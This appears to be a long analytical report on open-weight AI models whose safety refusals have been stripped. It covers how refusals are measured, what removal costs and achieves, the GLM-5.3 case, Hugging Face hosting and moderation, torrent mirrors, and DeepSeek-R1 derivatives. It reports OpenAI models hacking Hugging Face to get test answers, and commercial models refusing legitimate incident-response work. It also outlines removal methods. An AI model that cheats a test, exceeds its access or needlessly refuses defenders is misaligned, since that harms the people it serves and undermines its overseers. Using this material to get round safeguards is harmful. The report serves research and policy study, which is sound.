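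Some of the disagreement also comes from how researchers detect refusals. Many search the answer for phrases such as "I cannot". In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) checked this method against two human annotators. A list of 30 common phrases found only a third of the refusals the annotators identified. One family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe, which the list did not include, and other refusals began too late in the answer for the search to find them. The researchers deliberately included such cases in the annotated sample, but even without them, the list found only 60% of the refusals.

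Abbas and colleagues then corrected the program and used it on eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. By its count, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits. After adjustment to match the human labels, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points. Some of the difference was error in the program, and some came from answers that neither refused nor helped. The adjustment is approximate because it relies on about 100 answers, and the annotators often disagreed about them.

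Keyword matching can also make a model look safer than it is, because it counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with one, even if it then helps, as some did in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. Judges that read the whole answer avoid this mistake but make others. In a test of Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya estimated the increase in harmful answers at 6.2 points using a judge model, and at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error, by reading a sample. Many answers hit the length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended not to count these as harmful.

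Chance also affects the results. Kaya's 8-bit copies had almost the same overall rates as the originals, yet the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual requests. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A developer who trains one model and tests it once could mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a safer recipe.

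## How far deliberate removal goes, and why people do it

The fine-tuners and redistributors in the last section weakened refusals unintentionally. Other people remove them on purpose, by training a model further or editing its weights, and neither method costs much. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that one team, using 2024 technology, removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Making a model resistant to jailbreaks does not prevent this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

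### How much stripped models still refuse

Sokhansanj measured the average compliance rate of 80.0% for modified models using 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. None came from the well-known test sets, because the makers of modified models may have trained on those. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers, and its verdicts on whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

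The estimate that stripped models kept about a quarter of the refusals slightly overstates their caution, because it counts every answer that didn't comply as a refusal. About 3% of their answers were errors or nonsense, and without these the estimate falls to about 21%.

The comparison also has a weakness that recalculation cannot fix, because the five unmodified models Sokhansanj used as controls did not include the originals of all 20 stripped models. One control, a distilled model from DeepSeek with 14 billion weights, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%.

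Stripping raised compliance more for some subjects than for others. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords), rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. It rose least for requests involving prejudice, perhaps because the people who strip models care less about those. Size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion.

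*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) avoided the control-group problem by testing the same six models before and after removing their safety training. The models had 4 to 14 billion weights. Three were ordinary chat models and three were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Halloran used two removal methods on each model, labelled A and B in this table of averages.

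| | Original | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, chat models | 93% | 24% | 33% |
| Refusal rate, reasoning models | 55% | 41% | 28% |
| Useful answers to requests for help with cyberattacks | 82% | 92% | 87% |
| Summaries with factual errors | 34% | 33% | 76% |

Refusal rates in the chat models fell by an average of 74.4% with A and 62.3% with B. These models therefore kept about 26% of their refusals with A, very close to Sokhansanj's quarter, and 38% with B. The reasoning models' rates fell by only 29.3% and 45.3%, partly because two of the three, both distilled models from DeepSeek, had few refusals to begin with. The one based on Llama refused 45% of harmful requests before Halloran changed anything, while Meta's own chat model of the same size refused 98%. This is some of the clearest evidence that distillation can reduce a model's refusals.

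Approach A had less effect on the third reasoning model, a version of Qwen3-4B, which refused 81% of the requests originally and still refused 71% afterward. Approach A removed more refusals in three of the six models, and the other approach removed more in the remaining three, so someone trying to remove a model's refusals cannot be sure in advance how well either will work.

### What stripping does to ability

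Halloran also gave the models seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Approach A lowered their scores by 2.2% on average and approach B by 13.4%. Approach B also more than doubled the share of summaries containing factual errors. Careless removal therefore produces a model that refuses fewer requests and makes more mistakes.

Such a model may be little use to an attacker. Halloran had each one write jailbreaks against two other models, for 12 pairings. Approach A raised the success rate in all 12, but approach B lowered it in six. Later fine-tuning on harmless examples cut the success of the models stripped with A by an average of 37.5%, so some of the added danger can be reversed.

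The effect on requests for help with cyberattacks depended on how much the original model had refused. Qwen3-4B's chat version gave useful answers to 68% of these requests before stripping and 98% afterwards, with either approach. Llama-3.1-8B gave useful answers to 98% even before stripping, although it had refused 98% of the harmful requests in the other test. Its safety training evidently covered little of this subject, so stripping could add few useful answers.

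Compliance and ability both matter, then, and Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined them in one measure. They first estimated what they call a model's effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the model's score on multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves but test knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks. The compliance rate is measured on a separate set of openly dangerous questions. The safety gap is the stripped model's result minus the original's.

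Llama models with 1 billion weights answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly, and those with 405 billion about 85%. Stripping hardly changed these scores. If stripping raised each model's compliance from 5% to 95%, the gap between the stripped and original versions, measured as accuracy times compliance, would be 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the small model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the large one. Dombrowski and colleagues measured the same growth with size in both families they studied, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. This is compatible with Sokhansanj's finding that size made no difference to compliance, because the gap also depends on how much the model knows.

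Most of the original models scored below 0.05 at every size. Anyone who tested only the originals would have seen no sign that larger models were more dangerous once their refusals were removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested versions of their models without refusals.

The numbers are better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that answered every question at random would score about 0.25. Choosing the right answer is also much easier than writing usable instructions, and a model may be less accurate on the questions it was trained to refuse.

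### GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, is neither. In Anthropic's tests, it built a complete working attack on known flaws in a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, succeeded 56 times.

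Anthropic then removed the safety training from a copy of GLM-5.3. The original had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered copy refused between 2% and 12%, depending on the test. Its answers to science questions were no worse. In a simulated cyberattack, it complied in all 50 trials. The computing cost about $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200.

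These results are more extreme than Sokhansanj's or Halloran's. Anthropic's researchers are experts, while many publishers of stripped models are hobbyists, and Halloran applied the same two recipes to every model. But such expertise may not be rare. The maker of one publicly available GLM-5.3 derivative reports that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

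Two of Anthropic's statements need qualifying. Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". A model that refuses over 90% of clearly harmful requests does have safeguards, so this must refer to how easily people can get past them. Fasano and colleagues also reported that the same attacks failed against Claude. According to Vonk, Anthropic could try only one of its three techniques on Claude, because the other two depend on access that it doesn't give customers. Keeping the weights private clearly protects Claude, but it is unknown whether Claude's refusals would last any longer than GLM-5.3's if someone had the weights.

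### Why people want fewer refusals

Many people who want a model with its safety training removed have ordinary reasons. Their most common complaint is probably that models refuse harmless requests. On GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page, under the heading *More refusals than 5.2*, one user called the model fantastic but wrote that "the refusals irk me" and that they sounded exactly like Claude's. Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks after the launch to finish safety testing and strengthen the model, and that work may have caused the refusals the user noticed.

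People also remove safety training so that models can help write fiction. A thriller may need a convincing threat from a kidnapper, and a model that breaks off to recommend a helpline is little help in writing it. Sokhansanj included "roleplay" among the search terms for finding models stripped of safety training, presumably because many of them are meant for interactive stories.

Researchers need stripped models to find out what a model can do, because a model may refuse a task whether or not it can do it. Halloran, Dombrowski's team and Anthropic all had to remove refusals to get their results. But none of this work requires anyone to publish the stripped model.

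Other people object to the values behind the refusals. Stokel-Walker interviewed the developer of one removal tool, who calls safety training "censorship". The word fits some cases better than others. Sokhansanj points out that Chinese law requires models to respect "socialist" values, and the status of Taiwan is a sensitive subject in China but not in most other places. A user in Taipei has good reason to reject a Chinese developer's refusals on that subject. But refusals of very different requests seem to share one mechanism, so a user who removes them to discuss Taiwan also gets a model that will write phishing messages.

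### When refusals hinder defenders

The best-known argument for less restricted models comes from an attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 an AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into part of the company's systems and stole several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attacker had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

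The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* later identified the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. The attackers were OpenAI models looking for the answers to a test they were taking.

Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a software team that asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for help with the security of its own program, and both refused. Closed-model developers accept more false alarms of this kind to prevent misuse, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The team's leader, who also wrote *When guardrails go wrong*, thinks the attack on Hugging Face showed that open models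 make cyber defence easier.

Hugging Face's account shows that a capable, fairly permissive model on the company's own hardware helped, but it is weaker evidence for stripping out refusals. Hugging Face named the ordinary GLM-5.2 and did not mention anyone removing its refusals. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The case for stripping gets stronger if open models become stricter. A security team that relied on GLM-5.2 and finds that GLM-5.3 refuses the same work has an obvious reason to remove the refusals or download a version without them.

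Closed-model companies can answer that defenders should apply for special access. Anthropic gives vetted organisations Mythos. Baptista and Chen, two journalists who covered GLM-5.3's release, describe Mythos as a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams need strong tools too. Many of them would probably not pass vetting, or not in time. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves, and check it, before an attack.

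### Objections and replies

The tool developer told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine", and that what people do with the answers is a separate matter. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the published models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering such a model to everybody.

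Woodward rightly distinguishes between a researcher who strips a model and keeps it private, which adds little risk, and a publisher, who can't control who downloads it. A ready-made download most helps people who have the motive to misuse a model but not the expertise to strip it themselves. The usual argument that publishing does little harm because removal is so cheap is less true of them than of an organised criminal group, which can easily afford $1,200. To run GLM-5.3, they would still need data-centre hardware, which Vonk notes anyone can rent.

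It is harder to settle who is responsible for a stripped model. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse, and a stranger undid the training. Vonk thinks such a person is "answerable to no one". Andrew Arditi, who led the research on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about stripped models.

So far there is little public evidence of serious harm. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers this a point against banning open models. This is a reasonable argument against the more alarming predictions, but a month is a short time and attacks are hard to trace to a particular model. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it had studied every recorded action of the attacker and still did not know which model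 was involved, or whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one.

The most dangerous abilities also reach open models a few months after closed ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as good at narrow hacking tasks as a Claude model from February. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. Defenders with access to the closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that can exploit them and has had its safety training removed.

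## How stripped models spread, and who hosts them

Thousands of stripped models are available to download, so people who want one rarely have to make it themselves. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the fullest account of how these models spread. It traces models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

The researchers searched the site for 55 terms that suggest someone has removed a model's refusals, including some in Chinese and Japanese. They also went through everything that 15 known and prolific makers had published. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages on which users publish a model or dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the candidates and rejected 30% of them as false matches. The rest fell into four groups:

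| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing refusals or similar purposes | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

No one checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The figures count repositories, so the same weights may be counted more than once. Like Sokhansanj's earlier search, this one would have missed stripped models with bland names and descriptions. The researchers searched 15 prolific makers exhaustively but relied on keywords for everyone else, which may overstate those 15 makers' share of the total.

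### From maker to application

Making stripped models and repackaging them are mostly separate activities. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that made stripped models and at least 1,011 that repackaged them. Only 24% of the makers also repackaged them, and 61% of the makers published a single model. Some repackagers compress particular models when users ask.

A company that sells access to AI models paid a well-known maker of stripped models to remove the safety training from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. Redistributors then published 73 repackaged versions of the stripped model. On GitHub, 77 projects used either the stripped model or the company's paid service. They included coding assistants, cybersecurity tools and at least one imitation of a chatbot sold to criminals.

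The researchers searched GitHub for such projects and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing programs. No human checked GPT-5's sorting on Hugging Face or the classification of applications.

The study classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. That category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include far less serious content. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. The study classed the other 75% of applications as "ambiguous", so it counted none as harmless, not even a tool for sorting documents. The 25% figure is best read as a rough estimate of how many developers advertise a bad purpose.

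Most of these applications seem to have few users. Together they had about 11,600 GitHub stars, or about seven each. Users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. But an application can bring a stripped model to people who would never download one. In 110 cases the developers mentioned the messaging service Telegram, where anyone can use a model by writing to a bot.

### Automation came after the demand

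Until November 2025, editing a model's refusals out of its weights required knowing how the model worked inside. Then a free program reduced the job to one command. Makers had published about 89 stripped originals a month over the previous 22 months. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of makers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The program accounts for only a little over half of the new originals. The rest, about 155 a month, is still well above the old rate of 89. Either other methods became more popular too, or some of the rest also came from the program. The second explanation is quite possible, because 38% of all the originals had no label identifying the tool used to make them.

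The number of new applications began to rise faster in mid-2025, months before the program appeared. GitHub users published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links the rise to the growth of another program, a popular one for running models at home, which has its own library of ready-to-use models. On this view, developers already had plenty of stripped models but lacked an easy way to install them. The timing fits, but ordinary open-weight models also improved a good deal in 2025, which would have encouraged developers too.

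### Why deleting the first upload does not remove the model

If the maker of a stripped model or Hugging Face deletes it, the copies in other people's accounts remain. The 3,471 originals have 8,164 compressed copies, an average of about 2.4 each. Some are in libraries that Hugging Face doesn't control. Compression also changes the files, so a host that searched for exact duplicates of a deleted model would not find its compressed copies.

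The number of copies per original varies widely. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other accounts, more than nine each. Without that maker, the average falls to about 1.9. Copying makes the most sought-after models the hardest to withdraw, but many obscure models probably have no copies at all, and deleting one of those may well remove it.

Three accounts published 52% of all the compressed copies, and the largest alone published 36%, using a partly automated system and a public request page. 10a Labs therefore calls redistribution the ecosystem's "narrowest point". Acting against a few redistributors would affect many more copies than acting against a few of the thousand or so makers.

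That seems to describe the market in early 2026 correctly, but it may not last if someone tests it. The three accounts are large because they automated a routine job. Compressing a model takes free software and no special knowledge, so other people could fill the requests instead. One of the three accounts, along with its 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data. The study reports that versions of these models survive elsewhere but doesn't count them, so it is unclear how much harder the models became to find.

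Action against redistributors, such as closing their accounts, would also affect people with no interest in stripped models. Another of the three had converted more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were stripped. That is about 1.4%, although the study reports 6%.

The supply of stripped models to applications may be even more concentrated. Of the applications, 43% mention the home program with its own library in their descriptions, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because the library includes it by default. If the library's owners dropped that family, they might inconvenience more developers than Hugging Face would by deleting thousands of repositories. The developers could still get the models from Hugging Face with a little more work.

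### What share of models are stripped

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The share of repositories connected with removing refusals is therefore roughly

12,360 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.0041, or about 0.4%.

The two numbers come from different months, March and September 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* put the total at over 2 million models in late 2025, which would make the share about 0.6%. Either way, stripped models are a very small part of the site.

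Stripped models would make up a higher percentage if the total counted only models that answer requests, which would be a fairer comparison. The 3 million include models that transcribe speech, label photographs or help search engines match documents, and none of these had refusals to remove.

The figure also does not measure use, since a repository that nobody has opened counts the same as one with a million downloads. The other 99.6% are not all safe, because they include base models that never had safety training, fine-tunes that lost refusals by accident, and original models that refuse very little.

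Downloads come closer to measuring use, and they are highly concentrated. Sokhansanj found in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that the top 5% of providers of modified models received over 60% of the downloads, and the top 20 (presumably 20%) received nearly 86%. 10a Labs mistakenly cites the first figure as a share of models. As in the 10a Labs data, a few popular accounts therefore matter far more than the length of the list suggests.

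Sokhansanj found that the most downloaded stripped models were uncompressed, even though more than half of the repositories used GGUF, the family of formats for home computers. This suggests that compression may not be what makes a stripped model useful. But some of those most downloaded models may be compressed, because he counted a model as uncompressed unless its name or description showed otherwise. The download counts also include redistributors, who have to download the full version before they can shrink it.

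Hugging Face counts downloads by repository, and some repositories hide the number. A person who runs a model on a newly rented machine each day may download it again every time, while a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Sokhansanj thinks this undercounting is small for stripped models. In October 2025 he found only one stripped model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that sells access to models running in data centres.

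### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

Hugging Face has no general ban on stripped models. Its content policy, which the monitoring service ConductAtlas quotes in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove a model or suspend the account behind it. ConductAtlas also notes a clause that lets the company moderate other material case by case.

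Consent is the main principle of Hugging Face's community policy. *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the company wants to respect people's consent to what they see and to how others represent them. This principle is useful for judging a fake video of a real person. It is less helpful for a text model that answers every request, because the model's existence doesn't violate any particular person's consent. Any harm depends on what a later user asks for.

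The cybersecurity rule depends on what a model's maker designed it to do. A maker who removes all refusals has made a model that will write malware, but may have wanted one that writes better stories. Makers sometimes reveal their intent by advertising a model for cyberattacks, but even then Hugging Face has applied the rule inconsistently.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as suitable for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker reported in November that the same maker still had another stripped version of GLM-5.3 on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts openly marketed models for attacks. One GLM-5.3 derivative's makers claimed they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

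If the name was the reason, a maker can easily get around the rule by uploading the same weights under a milder title. There may be a better explanation, such as a complaint about that one model. Users can report a repository, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report opens a public discussion on the repository's page. This is fair to the uploader, who can see the accusation, but it could discourage some people from reporting and draw others to the model.

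Hugging Face's moderation was uneven before stripped models became a concern. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the site deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar models of Joe Biden. The site hosts more than 3 million models and can't examine each one closely, and much of what it removes probably depends on who complains and how loudly.

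Stokel-Walker found that by July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models tagged with terms for missing safeguards. This count is lower than 10a Labs' total for March because it includes only models with those tags.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy the site

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the company that enforces these rules, for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion is cash for shareholders, and up to $1 billion is Nvidia stock to retain employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026).

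Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". He said it would accept open models from every developer, support rival chips and clouds, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. These promises make commercial sense. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the site's neutrality is a large part of why 18 million developers use it, and that Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue for their presence.

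Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. In late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key channel for distributing AI and a way to hurt its rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

Nvidia would get less from buying Hugging Face than Oracle got from buying Sun. Oracle acquired the copyright in OpenOffice.org, but the models on Hugging Face would still belong to the people and companies that made them, under their own licences. Nvidia would acquire the website, including its search function, content rules and download records. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points to the value of these records, since Nvidia could see which models and datasets were becoming popular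 before its competitors did.

Users who wanted to leave Hugging Face would have the same problem LibreOffice's founders had with the extension catalogue, but on a much larger scale. Most licences would let them copy the models, but someone would have to pay to store millions of them and persuade developers to look for models on a new site.

Huang's promises also resemble Sun's promise of an independent foundation in that a company made them and users have no vote on whether it keeps them. Nvidia repeated the commitment to openness in a filing to the US financial regulator, so abandoning it quickly would be embarrassing. In the same filing, Nvidia warns that governments could restrict open models and that this would affect the platform.

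Huang didn't mention stripped models in his announcement. He wrote that Nvidia could improve the site's safety and its evaluation of models, which might lead to stricter moderation. Because of its size, Nvidia has more to lose than Hugging Face if criminals use a model from its own website. But it also profits when people run open models of any kind, because most of them run on its chips.

Some users expect Hugging Face to get worse. In comments on the site, one predicted slower downloads, advertisements and new terms of service, and was already looking for alternatives. Another replied that open models should move to a network without a central owner. In *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*, the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reported similar worries among developers and saw a growing risk for China's open models, which depend on an American site to reach users abroad.

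### What a mirror copies

Several groups are now building the kind of network the second commenter wanted. Most use BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another's computers. People feared losing access before the Nvidia deal. AI-Radar described an earlier network whose creators worried that governments would restrict Chinese models.

A members-only archive appeared in the autumn of 2026. Its anonymous operators collect the models they consider most likely to vanish and give members credit for keeping copies available, at four times the normal rate for a model that only one person holds. A developer who examined its public catalogue for the Korean forum PyTorchKR on 1 December found 33 models, totalling about 936 gigabytes. Of these, 23 (70%) were stripped, compared with about 0.4% on Hugging Face.

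The developer also checked the files against the originals using hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the contents do. All 33 matched. A mirrored model therefore behaves exactly like the original and keeps all of its refusals. Mirrors preserve safety training better than almost any derivative does, but a mirror of a model without safety training will also lack it.

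The archive is a backup in case the source repositories are removed, though all of them were still on Hugging Face and open to everyone. Its operators have also planned for the archive itself closing, and the catalogue contains enough information for someone else to rebuild the network around the same files.

A mirror copies a model's files but not the controls on the original download. Deleting a model from Hugging Face does not remove it from the mirror. People who download from a mirror can also skip a developer's requirement to accept conditions or identify themselves. A court order or complaint has to go to each host separately, and with BitTorrent the hosts may be dozens of private individuals. Hugging Face also has a security company scan models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Users of a mirror may not see the results.

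Mirrors can have their own rules. The archive's staff review every upload, accept only models under certain licences and warn members about files that can run code. They don't check whether a model is dangerous. They also got the licence wrong on four of the 33 entries, which carried the permissive Apache licence although, according to the original pages, the base model's licence applied.

Another public torrent site lists ordinary research models alongside stripped ones and advertises links that "can never be taken down". This is an exaggeration, because a torrent stops being available when the last person with a full copy stops sharing it, which may happen quickly for unpopular models. Hugging Face keeps a model online even if nobody has downloaded it for a year.

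### Withdrawn models that users put back

People were restoring withdrawn models long before these networks existed, usually by re-uploading them to Hugging Face. In April 2024 a Microsoft team released a family of language models called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later, explaining that they had missed the toxicity testing Microsoft required. Users had already downloaded the weights, and the Apache licence let them publish copies.

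In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face, removing the best-known page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working, and developers lost some time. Other users had copies, one of which soon became the usual source, so the deletion hardly affected access to the model.

A larger case involved models that imitate real people. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, deleted at least 50,000 of them after it changed its rules in May 2025. In July, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded about 5,000, around a tenth, to Hugging Face, which did not respond to the outlet's questions. Some of the others may have moved elsewhere, but perhaps nobody cared enough about the rest to save them. Deletion can therefore shrink a large collection of little-used models, even though it failed with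 WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which many people wanted.

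## Derivatives that keep, change or restore safety behaviour

OpenOffice.org's two successors started from nearly the same code and treated it differently. Derivatives of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, allow a similar comparison. Perplexity, an American search company, removed the model's political censorship. Microsoft did the same, but also trained it to refuse more harmful requests. Huawei and Zhejiang University trained it to refuse both harmful and political requests more reliably. Developers who change a model's weights can therefore add refusals as well as remove them, and they have some choice about which ones.

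### R1 1776

When asked about subjects the Chinese government censors, DeepSeek-R1 often refused or recited the official position. Perplexity listed about 300 of these subjects and trained the model further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity did not disclose where the new answers came from.

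The result was Perplexity's *R1 1776*. Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 sensitive prompts, and people and AI judges checked for evasive or sanitised answers. They rated every answer uncensored, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had censored about 85%, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. The two models scored almost the same on four tests of language and mathematics, although Microsoft later found that R1 1776 had become much worse at mathematics problems in Chinese. Perplexity's page for the model gives no results for harmful requests.

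Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) provide some of that missing evidence in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. Their program gets a model to list subjects it will not discuss, then tries six requests about each and counts the subject as refused if the model declines at least half. They used it on a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. An 8-bit copy refused requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm, as DeepSeek's version did.

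The same 8-bit copy also refused questions on ten groups of subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan and human rights. At full precision, R1 1776 refused none of them. Asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision model described the protests, while the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologised. Quantisation had restored refusals that Perplexity had removed. It may have strengthened the protective refusals too, so the 8-bit results don't show how many of those the full-precision model kept.

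One possible explanation is that rounding erased part of Perplexity's change. Suppose a weight was 0.1370 in DeepSeek's model and Perplexity's training moved it to 0.1375. If the 8-bit copy can store only multiples of 0.003, both round to 0.138 and the change disappears. Kadadekar and Kaya found that 8-bit copies behaved almost exactly like the originals, but they tested models as their makers had released them. Behaviour recently trained in or out may be more fragile.

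DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter model by distillation, training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from DeepSeek-R1. In these tests, Llama answered questions on the political subjects and DeepSeek's version refused them, so the refusals very probably came from the training answers. A student model can evidently learn refusals from its teacher as well as lose its own.

### Protective and political refusals

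A test that only counts refusals scores a refusal to help with a poison the same as a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, though the first protects a potential victim and the second protects a government from criticism. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, argue that safety training and censorship have the same objective, to stop a model from producing what its trainer does not want; which name people use depends on their values.

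That is a fair description of the training, but it doesn't make the two equally hard to justify. Few people would put a question about Taiwan in the same category as a request for ransomware. The difficult cases are in between, such as a request for help organising an illegal protest.

Political censorship is also harder to measure, because much of it does not look like refusal. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) separates "hard" censorship, in which the model openly refuses, from "soft" censorship, in which it leaves facts out or rewrites history. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, on 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 had censored. It classed 1,344 of V3's answers as censored, but only 48 of those were open refusals, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

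Whether someone can remove one kind of refusal and keep another seems to depend on the model. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tried to remove only political refusals from three of Alibaba's Qwen models. They adjusted each model's internal signals while it ran, without changing its weights, so they did not produce derivatives, but the same question applies to derivatives. They used 340 prompts about Chinese politics and 100 openly harmful requests.

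| Model | Political refusals, before and after | Protective refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion weights, reasoning | 92%, 24% | 99%, 99% |
| 4 billion weights, reasoning | 81%, 35% | 98%, 78% |
| 4 billion weights, chat | 89%, 33% | 99%, 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues think that the large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while the small ones represent them all in much the same way. If so, the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found may be too simple for larger models. Someone who wants a large model to discuss Taiwan may be able to get one that still refuses to write phishing messages, but people who run small models at home have less choice.

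The separation between political and protective refusals was imperfect. The 99% came from the best of eight attempts on the large model, and in the other seven, protective refusals fell to between 81% and 92%. The best attempt also cut the model's score on engineering questions from 77% to 68%. The researchers had considered 30% to 40% a reasonable rate of political refusals, because some prompts involved incitement to insurrection. The model refused only 24%, so it was probably answering a few requests they would have wanted it to decline.

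### Versions with added safety

In April 2025, Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had repaired partly with open safety data from another organisation, Ai2. The training used 110,000 safety examples from Ai2's Tulu 3 and about 350,000 examples in several languages on subjects where Microsoft had found bias. DeepSeek-R1 itself wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets, according to Microsoft's catalogue.

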